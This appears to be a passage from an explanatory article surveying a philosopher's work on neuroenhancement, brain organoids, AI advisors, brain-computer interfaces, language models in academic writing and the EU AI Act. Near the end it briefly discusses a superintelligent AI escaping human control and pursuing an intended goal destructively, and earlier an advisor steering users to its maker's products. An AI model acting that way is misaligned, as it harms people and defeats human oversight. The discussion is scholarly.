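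- Indirect coercion involves no such expectation. If a drug raises productivity and an employer simply hires the most productive applicants, everyone who wants the job comes under pressure to take it.

Erler opposes most direct coercion, and he opposes compulsion except perhaps in highly exceptional circumstances. He argues that indirect coercion does not in itself justify special legal protection for people who don't want to enhance themselves. He compares them with "Neo-Luddites", who reject most modern technology. Suppose a Neo-Luddite wants an academic career but refuses to use a computer or email. It would be kind of a university to accommodate him, but few people would say that it wronged him by rejecting his application. Erler thinks this attitude is justified because the benefits of computers, such as faster medical research and safer flights, outweigh the pressure to use them. Effective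 neuroenhancers would bring similar benefits, since tired doctors would make fewer mistakes and air traffic controllers would stay alert. He concludes that, other things being equal, people should accept the pressure to use neuroenhancers too.

The argument assumes that the drugs work, and Erler acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. In one study, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved the memory and decision-making of sleep-deprived doctors. But researchers believe that amphetamines increase truck drivers' risk of accidents, even though they keep the drivers awake.

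Unlike a computer, a pill also enters the body. Erler thinks the right to bodily integrity explains why most employers should not order their staff to enhance themselves. He allows possible exceptions where lives are at stake, noting that some American hospitals have dismissed workers who refused flu vaccination. He does not think the right rules out indirect coercion. One of his examples of indirect coercion is an employer who prefers applicants with no objection to vaccination. But such an employer has an expectation about vaccination, which by Erler's own definition looks more like direct coercion.

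Erler would object even to indirect coercion if the enhancer were unsafe, helped people adapt to oppressive circumstances, or had bad side effects beyond health. Adderall, an amphetamine, can cause addiction, psychosis and heart problems, so he thinks it would be wrong to pressure even air traffic controllers to take it. If students really needed such drugs to keep up with their classmates, he thinks this might justify a ban on non-medical use, with drug tests if necessary.

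Erler set out to answer worries about coercion from writers such as Jacob Appel, who argued in *When the boss turns pusher* (2008) that discrimination by employers and insurers against people who choose not to enhance themselves is a threat serious enough to justify legislation. IEEE Brain's *Work & Employment Preamble* warns that unequal relations at work can worsen the ethical problems of neurotechnology or create new ones. Erler's condition about oppressive circumstances addresses part of this concern. But he applies his conclusion even to "unconditional" coercion, where the alternatives are so bad that nobody could reasonably be expected to refuse. The benefits he cites seem too uneven to support this, since safer flights might justify considerable pressure on a few professions but more cheerful waiters would not. In his thesis, he had suggested that a short-acting mood drug could wear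 off by the evening, but that does little for someone who doesn't want to feel artificially cheerful during the day.

### Enhancement research on soldiers

Armies have used stimulants for decades and now fund research on brain implants. In *The Ethics of Biomedical Military Research*, Erler and Müller (2021) ask how much risk researchers may impose on the people who test such enhancements. They examine a common view, which they call "the Assumption", that therapies typically offer a better balance of benefit and risk than enhancements do because ill people have less to lose than healthy ones. On this view, enhancement research should therefore involve less potential harm or promise greater benefits.

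Maxwell Mehlman and Jessica Berg had objected that a large boost to normal intelligence could be worth more than a cure for a minor skin irritation. Erler and Müller agree, so they limit the comparison to interventions with benefits of similar size. They add that enhancement can matter more than therapy in combat, where an artificial "super" lung that gave a healthy soldier exceptional endurance might do more to prevent capture or death than one that restored an injured soldier to normal.

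Their main criticism is that the Assumption treats therapy and enhancement as separate classes. They divide enhancements into three categories:

- Therapeutic enhancements also remedy an illness or disability. A brain implant that lets a paralysed patient control a computer by thought restores one ability by adding another that healthy people lack.
- Preventive enhancements directly protect healthy people from disease or disability, like the anthrax vaccine that the US military gave its personnel from 1998 to 2008.
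- Pure enhancements neither remedy nor prevent any such condition. An implant that sharpened a normal memory would be one.

Erler and Müller keep the stricter standard for pure enhancements, at least when researchers test them in reasonably safe conditions, so they correct the Assumption more than they overturn it. Mehlman, in *Bioethics of military performance enhancement*, distinguishes enhancement from interventions meant to prevent or treat disease. This distinction is simpler, but it makes a device with both purposes hard to classify.

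Erler and Müller conclude from the three categories that researchers, when they have a choice, should test devices such as brain implants as therapeutic enhancements first. Suppose DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to test an implant for controlling drones by thought. A healthy volunteer and a paralysed one would gain the same new ability, but the paralysed volunteer would also recover some lost function. This extra benefit doesn't favour therapeutic enhancement for every intervention. A person with a sleep disorder might need 200 mg of modafinil to become as alert as a healthy person on 100 mg, and the higher dose could cancel the benefit.

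The proposal places experimental risks on people who are already ill or injured, and soldiers are also used to obeying orders. Erler and Müller reply that participation must be fully voluntary, that anyone who declines must receive the best established therapy, and that experts should set a limit on risk that no benefit can override. Researchers should also be reasonably confident that the device will meet the patient's medical needs about as well as the established therapy. These safeguards would prevent open coercion, but they give less protection to a paralysed soldier who feels unable to refuse because established medicine has so little to offer.

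### Sport and deep brain stimulation

Two narrower papers concern direct interventions in the brain. In a 2020 article on "neuro-doping", the use of such interventions to improve athletic performance, Erler examines the objection that achievement in endurance sports depends partly on overcoming inner challenges through effort. If brain stimulation made the last miles of a marathon feel easier, a faster time might be less of an achievement. The other paper, published online in 2019, replies to Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues, who had argued that neuroethicists exaggerate the effects of deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, on patients' personality and identity. In the abstract on PhilArchive, Erler agrees that the debate needs better evidence and more careful reasoning, but he questions the claim that its conclusions have little real-world relevance.

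### Brain organoids

Scientists transplant human brain organoids into animals so that the organoids can mature further than in a dish, and to test drugs and ways of repairing the brain. In *Human Brain Organoid Transplantation*, Erler (2024) asks whether a transplant could enhance an animal's brain enough to change the animal's moral status, or how much it matters morally for its own sake. Many experts consider this worry premature. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned in 2021 that talk of human-like abilities in this research could mislead the public. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun holds that full moral status requires human-like self-consciousness, which no such animal is likely to develop soon.

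Erler thinks this threshold is too high and proposes setting it at the cognitive level of great apes, drawing on DeGrazia's idea of a "borderline person". He argues that Hyun's requirement is not compelling enough to rely on when a mistake could seriously harm an animal. A lower threshold also fits the protections great apes already have, and it gives more human beings a claim, for their own sake, to protection from harmful research. On this view, a monkey with a transplant could gain full moral status without becoming human-like.

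Erler wants experts to agree on exactly where the threshold lies. He suggests several tests for identifying animals that cross it, including whether they recognize themselves in a mirror and whether they understand that others can have false beliefs. Such an animal would be entitled to greater protection from harm and to a minimum quality of life. He thinks that knowingly enhancing an animal to this level would not always be wrong, but may often be wrong in the cases that could arise in the foreseeable future.

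His argument lowers the threshold but doesn't show that any animal is close to it. *Beyond consciousness*, the 2025 review that Erler co-wrote with Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, found only one study in which researchers had transplanted organoids into monkeys, and only one in which a transplant seemed to have enhanced an animal, by making mice respond more fearfully. The change could matter morally even though the mice were nowhere near human-like, because an animal that feels more fear is easier to harm. The surgery is a more immediate concern, since researchers have to make a cavity in the animal's brain, and the organoid then compresses the tissue around it.

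Kataoka and colleagues also discuss organoids that stay in the laboratory. Most experts think these are unlikely to be conscious at present, and the review suggests that consciousness may not be the most immediate ethical problem. Because many people regard brain organoids as morally sensitive, the review recommends asking cell donors to consent to a specific project, or to the rules that will govern the use of their cells, rather than to research in general. In August 2024, no country had a governance framework specifically for brain organoids. The review also mentions that future organoid transplants might change patients psychologically, but cites Gilbert's work on deep brain stimulation as a warning against exaggerating such changes.

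Ishida and colleagues drew up the 2026 consensus of the Asia Pacific Neuroethics Working Group after a meeting in Singapore in November 2024. It focuses mainly on sentience, the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and less on the question of full moral status that Erler had raised. The group considers today's organoids very unlikely to be sentient and criticizes the term "mini-brains" as misleading. It agrees that an organoid capable of feeling pain would deserve some moral consideration.

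The group does not think sentience alone would justify a ban, because scientists already experiment on mice, which are certainly sentient. Ishida and colleagues recommend requiring a stronger justification the closer an organoid comes to sentience. Researchers would have to show that their work is important, that it requires organoids and that no less problematic method exists. The group also warns that banning organoid research could lead scientists to use more animals, which would probably suffer far more than the organoids.

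## What does Erler say about artificial intelligence?

Erler came to artificial intelligence through the debate about enhancement, and he mostly asks whether AI can improve the people who use it. His main work on the subject is "AI as IA", the chapter he wrote with Müller. The chapter appeared in 2023, but Erler and Müller consulted most of its web sources in the first half of 2021. Their examples are voice assistants such as Siri and the game-playing program AlphaZero, not the chatbots that became popular after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their picture of the technology is therefore out of date, but most of their arguments don't depend on it.

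### Augmentation without enhancement

Erler and Müller suspected that the AI systems of the near future would mostly resemble calculators. A calculator does arithmetic for people without improving their own mathematical ability, so philosophers often call it a mere tool and reserve "enhancement" for technologies that change how a person functions. Similarly, a program can pick good investments without making its owner a better investor.

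They introduced the wider category of "intellectual augmentation" (IA) to cover such systems. It includes any technological improvement in decision-making or mental performance. If the technology also alters the person's own functioning, it is an enhancement as well; otherwise it is "simply" IA. The improvement can be direct or indirect, so a brain-computer interface (BCI) would count as IA whether it stimulated a woman's brain to sharpen her focus or merely alerted her when her mind wandered.

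### AI advisors and brain-computer interfaces

AI advisors are systems that help people make decisions. In 2021 they included voice assistants that recommended restaurants, software that helped doctors diagnose patients, and "robo-advisors" that offered financial planning, often for less than human advisers charged. Each covered a narrow range of decisions. Philosophers were more interested in a system that could give moral advice, and they had proposed two main designs.

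One comes from *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017), which starts from the observation that people often fail to meet their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may still throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. She would tell the advisor which values matter to her, and it would gather the facts and work out which option best fits those values. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so a utilitarian and a religious believer could get different advice in the same situation. For people who can't state their principles, the advisor could ask what they think is right in various cases and infer rules from their answers.

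Lara and Deckers proposed the other design in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019). They consider it dangerous to make people more moral with biotechnology, an approach Erler had cautiously defended, and prefer to use AI. Their assistant would question its users, as Socrates did, so that they think more carefully and reach better conclusions themselves.

Giubilini and Savulescu wanted an advisor better informed than any human moral expert, and Erler and Müller point out that such an advisor would be superhuman within one domain. If engineers could build it, they could probably also build advisors on money, health, careers and happiness, since these subjects don't obviously require more complex reasoning than morality does.

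Erler and Müller thought that full superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field, was unlikely in the near term. Their examples of superhuman AI were narrow systems such as AlphaZero. By late 2026, general-purpose models were doing a much wider range of work, including the academic writing that Erler discussed in 2023, so the judgement now looks less secure.

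BCIs are the other technology in the chapter. Some read brain activity through implanted electrodes, which give a sharper signal but require surgery. Others use external sensors, such as a headset that records the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Most BCIs are meant for patients, and let paralysed people operate wheelchairs, tablets or artificial limbs by thought. But the company BrainCo had also designed an EEG headband that reported pupils' attention levels to their teachers, and its trials in Chinese schools caused controversy. Armies were interested in thought-controlled drones and in silent communication between soldiers' brains. "Bi-directional" BCIs, which both read and stimulate the brain, were still in development.

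Elon Musk proposed that people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces so that it would not make them obsolete. Erler and Müller note that the details of this plan were much less clear than its ambition, but they conclude that the case for such a merger will probably grow stronger as AI surpasses people in more fields, including moral deliberation.

### Does relying on AI weaken the mind?

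The chapter's main philosophical argument concerns an objection to AI advisors that work well. A moral advisor might give sound advice without improving anyone's moral reasoning, because it would hand over the conclusion "on a plate". Users would then lack authenticity in the sense that they would not be doing the reasoning themselves, which is separate from whether their choices express their true selves. Their ability to reason might also atrophy from lack of practice, so augmentation could make them less capable.

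Erler and Müller cite the philosopher John Danaher for this worry, but Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, attributes it to the writer Nicholas Carr and concludes that it is no "knockdown objection". Carr relied partly on experiments by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, who gave people a puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river. Some participants used software that showed which moves were allowed, and others had no such help. Those with help were quicker at first, but those without it later solved the puzzle more efficiently, made fewer wrong moves, and remembered the solution better after eight months. These experiments are evidence that help can reduce learning, but they covered only one kind of problem, and the software was far simpler than an AI that gives advice in conversation.

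Danaher accepts that people may lose skills they hand over to AI, but asks whether those skills matter. He found budgeting tedious and did it badly. Since his bank began tracking his spending automatically, he has saved more and stopped keeping a mental account, which he considers a good trade. He would avoid AI assistance where the task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight.

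Erler and Müller's first reply is similar. They imagine Theodore, who wants to invest his savings for retirement but doesn't want to master investing. They argue that he could reasonably leave most of the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, and spend his time on things he finds more rewarding, and that nobody should criticize him for not developing his investment skills.

Erler and Müller think this reply works less well for moral choices. Suppose someone always defers to a moral advisor on weighty questions and can defend her decisions only by repeating its explanation. They say she has failed to develop an important aspect of herself as a human person. They don't argue for this at length, but the contrast with Theodore is plausible. People can respect a man who doesn't know why his pension fund holds bonds, but they would be disturbed if he didn't know why he had reported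 his brother to the police.

Another possible reply draws on the extended mind thesis, the claim that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who first proposed it, gave three conditions for this:

1. The resource is reliably available and the person typically uses it.
2. The person accepts the information it provides more or less automatically.
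3. The information is easy to get at when needed.

Suppose Theodore carries a moral advisor on his phone, consults it regularly and always accepts its advice without hesitation. If the device is part of his mind, its moral reasoning is also his, so relying on it is not inauthentic. Erler and Müller think the main weakness of this reply is that it depends on a controversial theory.

Even people who accept the theory could reject the reply. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold 2019) defends the idea that AI can extend the mind, but excludes tasks that a person hands over completely. A program that translates a whole novel for someone has not extended her mind, though it may do so if she works with it interactively, learns where it fails and corrects it. An advisor that delivers finished moral verdicts looks more like the first case. Clark's second condition raises another difficulty, because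 it makes Theodore's reasoning his own only if he accepts the advice almost automatically, and that habit is what seemed wrong with the person who always defers.

Erler and Müller prefer to answer that AI advisors need not replace moral reasoning. A Socratic advisor would prompt users to reason, while other devices might only warn them when they are too tired to judge well, or help them keep track of their charitable goals. Even when an advisor suggests a solution, users can examine its justification and reject the recommendation, as they can with a human advisor, and this could enrich their thinking.

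This answer shows that people can use AI advisors without losing the habit of moral reasoning, but not that they will. In discussing privacy, Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90 per cent of internet users agreed to terms of service they had not read. Many people may also skip an advisor's justifications, especially if its advice is usually good. How much the atrophy objection matters therefore depends on how designers build these systems and how people use them.

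### Misleading products and monitored workers

Many devices may not work as advertised. Some researchers thought the most pressing problem with consumer EEG headsets was that companies exaggerated their benefits. A company could also program an AI advisor to steer users towards its own products or those of its partners. Erler and Müller suggest optional certification, like that for human professionals. They also want AI advisors to give a detailed justification for every recommendation, though they acknowledge this may be technically difficult.

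Erler and Müller consider an employer who orders staff to wear attention-monitoring headsets. Because the headsets require no surgery, the right to bodily integrity gives staff less reason to object than it would with an implant, and Erler and Müller suggest that the order may be no worse than compulsory training. This goes beyond Erler's earlier defence of indirect coercion, in which nobody gives an order.

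They are also not convinced that the headsets would violate mental privacy. They accept that a device that could decode particular thoughts would bring down the "last bastion" of that privacy and need careful regulation. But they think monitoring attention is different, since teachers are already allowed to watch a class and call out pupils who seem distracted. The comparison is imperfect, because a teacher only occasionally notices what pupils show in their behaviour, whereas a headset continuously records something pupils might have been able to hide.

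Erler and Müller find other objections stronger. Workers may feel oppressively watched, or feel that their employer is treating them like children. Monitoring might also violate "cognitive liberty", the freedom from unwanted interference with one's brain processes, if that includes a right to daydream occasionally at work. And a headset might detect that someone is concentrating without showing whether she is concentrating on her job or her phone, so it would be wrong to base rewards and punishments on its readings.

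They apply the same concern to fairness. They argue that employers should reward performance rather than concentration, because some people perform better while distracted than others do at full attention. Schools should not penalize pupils with ADHD, or gifted pupils who are bored, for low attention scores, although the data could help teachers identify and support them. Companies could also use their data to improve working conditions, for example by allowing naps.

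Augmentation could also widen inequalities if only some people can afford it. Training would not help everyone, because some people's brain activity may be harder for a BCI to read. An AI health advisor might serve ethnic minorities less well if its training data included too few of them. Erler and Müller recommend more diverse data, but add that a biased system can still be less biased than human judgement.

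### Language models in academic writing

Erler discussed generative AI directly in 2023, in response to an experiment reported in *AUTOGEN* by Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues. They had further trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on their own published papers so that the models could suggest ideas and draft text in their style. They considered many of the results better than the ordinary model's.

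In *Publish with AUTOGEN or Perish?*, Erler (2023) worried about how such tools would affect a profession that already rewards publishing as much as possible. Researchers might produce more papers of barely publishable quality, and journals might not find enough reviewers for them. Reviewers could use AI to work faster, but might then stop reading the papers in full.

Erler's most distinctive concern is that academics will come to think alike. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mentioned that AI might make everyone's prose sound similar, but Erler thinks the effect on ideas could matter more. If a few companies supply the models, and thousands of researchers ask them which ethical issues a new technology raises, many will get the same list. Pressure to publish leaves researchers less time to develop their own ideas, so they rely on the models more, publish faster and increase the pressure. A model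 trained on a researcher's own work might preserve her style without solving this problem, because her reasoning is much harder to imitate than her writing.

Erler opposes a ban, which would be hard to enforce because software can't reliably detect AI-generated text. He wants guidelines for responsible use, and he wants editors and hiring committees to insist on work that nobody could produce by copying a model's answer. He also notes that researchers could ask a model to suggest neglected topics or challenges to orthodoxy. His main remedy depends on careful reviewers, but he expects reviewers to be overwhelmed.

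Porsdam Mann and his co-authors answered their critics in *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*. They quoted Erler's remarks on quality with approval and agreed that competitive pressure was a serious concern, but thought that only a radical change in how universities fund and evaluate research would remove it. They added that academics could use the time saved to work less. By December 2025, academics were using generative AI widely in research and writing, according to the review *The Epistemic Downside of Using LLM-Based Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2025).

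The philosopher Sven Nyholm, another of the commentators, questioned whether a tool like AUTOGEN enhances its user at all. According to Porsdam Mann and his co-authors, he observed that nobody thinks scholars who write in the style of the philosopher Saul Kripke have enhanced Kripke's work. He also imagined a scholar whose severe impairments prevent them from writing and who secretly publishes papers produced by an AUTOGEN. Nyholm suggested that a fully competent model would be more like a co-author, a "digital twin" whose work the scholar can't take credit for. In Erler and Müller's terms, the model might help such a scholar achieve more, but it would not have enhanced the scholar's own abilities.

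### What the EU should ban

Erler's short article *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2022) discusses three of the uses of AI that the European Commission's draft law, published in April 2021, would prohibit.

Erler thought the law's wording on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways was too vague. If addiction to social media is a psychological harm, the law might seem to require a ban on Facebook unless the company redesigned its product. He doubted that the drafters intended this and asked them to clarify the scope.

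He gave more support to the ban on general "social scoring" by public authorities. States already keep scores for particular purposes, such as penalty points for bad driving, but a score for being a good citizen would be easier to abuse. An authoritarian government could deduct points for "fake news" and apply that label to any speech it disliked. He argued that even with safeguards, a state that rated people as good or bad citizens would patronize and stigmatize them. He was reluctant to extend the ban to private companies, since people should be free to join an app on which users rate each other, if they are informed and can refuse without unacceptable consequences.

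He was least certain about police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. Such systems threaten privacy and can lead to wrongful arrests, but an indefinite ban would prevent police from solving or stopping some crimes. He suggested that governments might suspend their use while the public debates under what conditions to allow them.

The bans have applied since February 2025. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that they cover uses that inevitably put the EU's fundamental rights and values at risk. The final law departs from Erler's view on social scoring, because it covers private bodies as well as public ones. On live biometric identification it is closer to him, since it combines a ban with exceptions. The draft had allowed police to look for suspects in crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and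 the Act raised this to four, as the software company Ibexa notes in *Did the EU just outlaw Skynet?*

### AI successors and catastrophic risk

Erler comes closest to the subject of catastrophic AI risk in a commentary on a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that human beings have great intrinsic value, which should be preserved if climate change or an incurable virus threatens to wipe them out. They suggest preparing humanoid robots that would learn to imitate the best human characteristics and would succeed humans only as a last resort, if people could not survive.

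In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler objects that the effort of creating AI successors might be better spent on preventing human extinction, including through work on AI safety. A superintelligent AI that escaped human control could cause that extinction, and it might also stop anyone from creating successors. Lavazza and Vilaça had already suggested that a large enough network of successors might defeat such an AI. Erler answers that people could build this network only if they had already learned to make powerful AI safe, in which case it should be able to save humanity too. This is a good answer about rogue AI, but it doesn't affect the case for successors in a pandemic or a climate disaster. Erler also grants that having no plan for the worst outcome could be irresponsible.

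Lavazza and Vilaça also suggested that the destructive AI might itself be an acceptable heir. Erler finds this unlikely. In the standard scenarios, such a system has no conscious experience and pursues a goal set by people in a way they never intended, for instance by infecting everyone with cancer to find a cure quickly.

He then asks how much a world of unconscious successors would be worth. On some theories of personal identity, people could survive as AI systems that continued their memories, beliefs and desires without any conscious experience. Erler doubts that this existence would be good for them, though it might be if knowledge and achievement are good in themselves. He asks how many people would want extra years of life as sleepwalkers, unaware of everything they did, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would consciously read. He concludes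 that the proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious, which makes it important to find out whether AI can be conscious, how to test for it and whether it would be ethical to create such systems.

Erler has written very little about catastrophic risk from AI or about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Judging by their titles, only three of the 34 works PhilArchive listed for him in February 2025 concern AI, and none is about alignment. The commentary on successors recommends safety work in a few paragraphs but proposes no method. In "AI as IA", he and Müller accept that they can't rule out an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people, but set it aside because its results are so hard to foresee.
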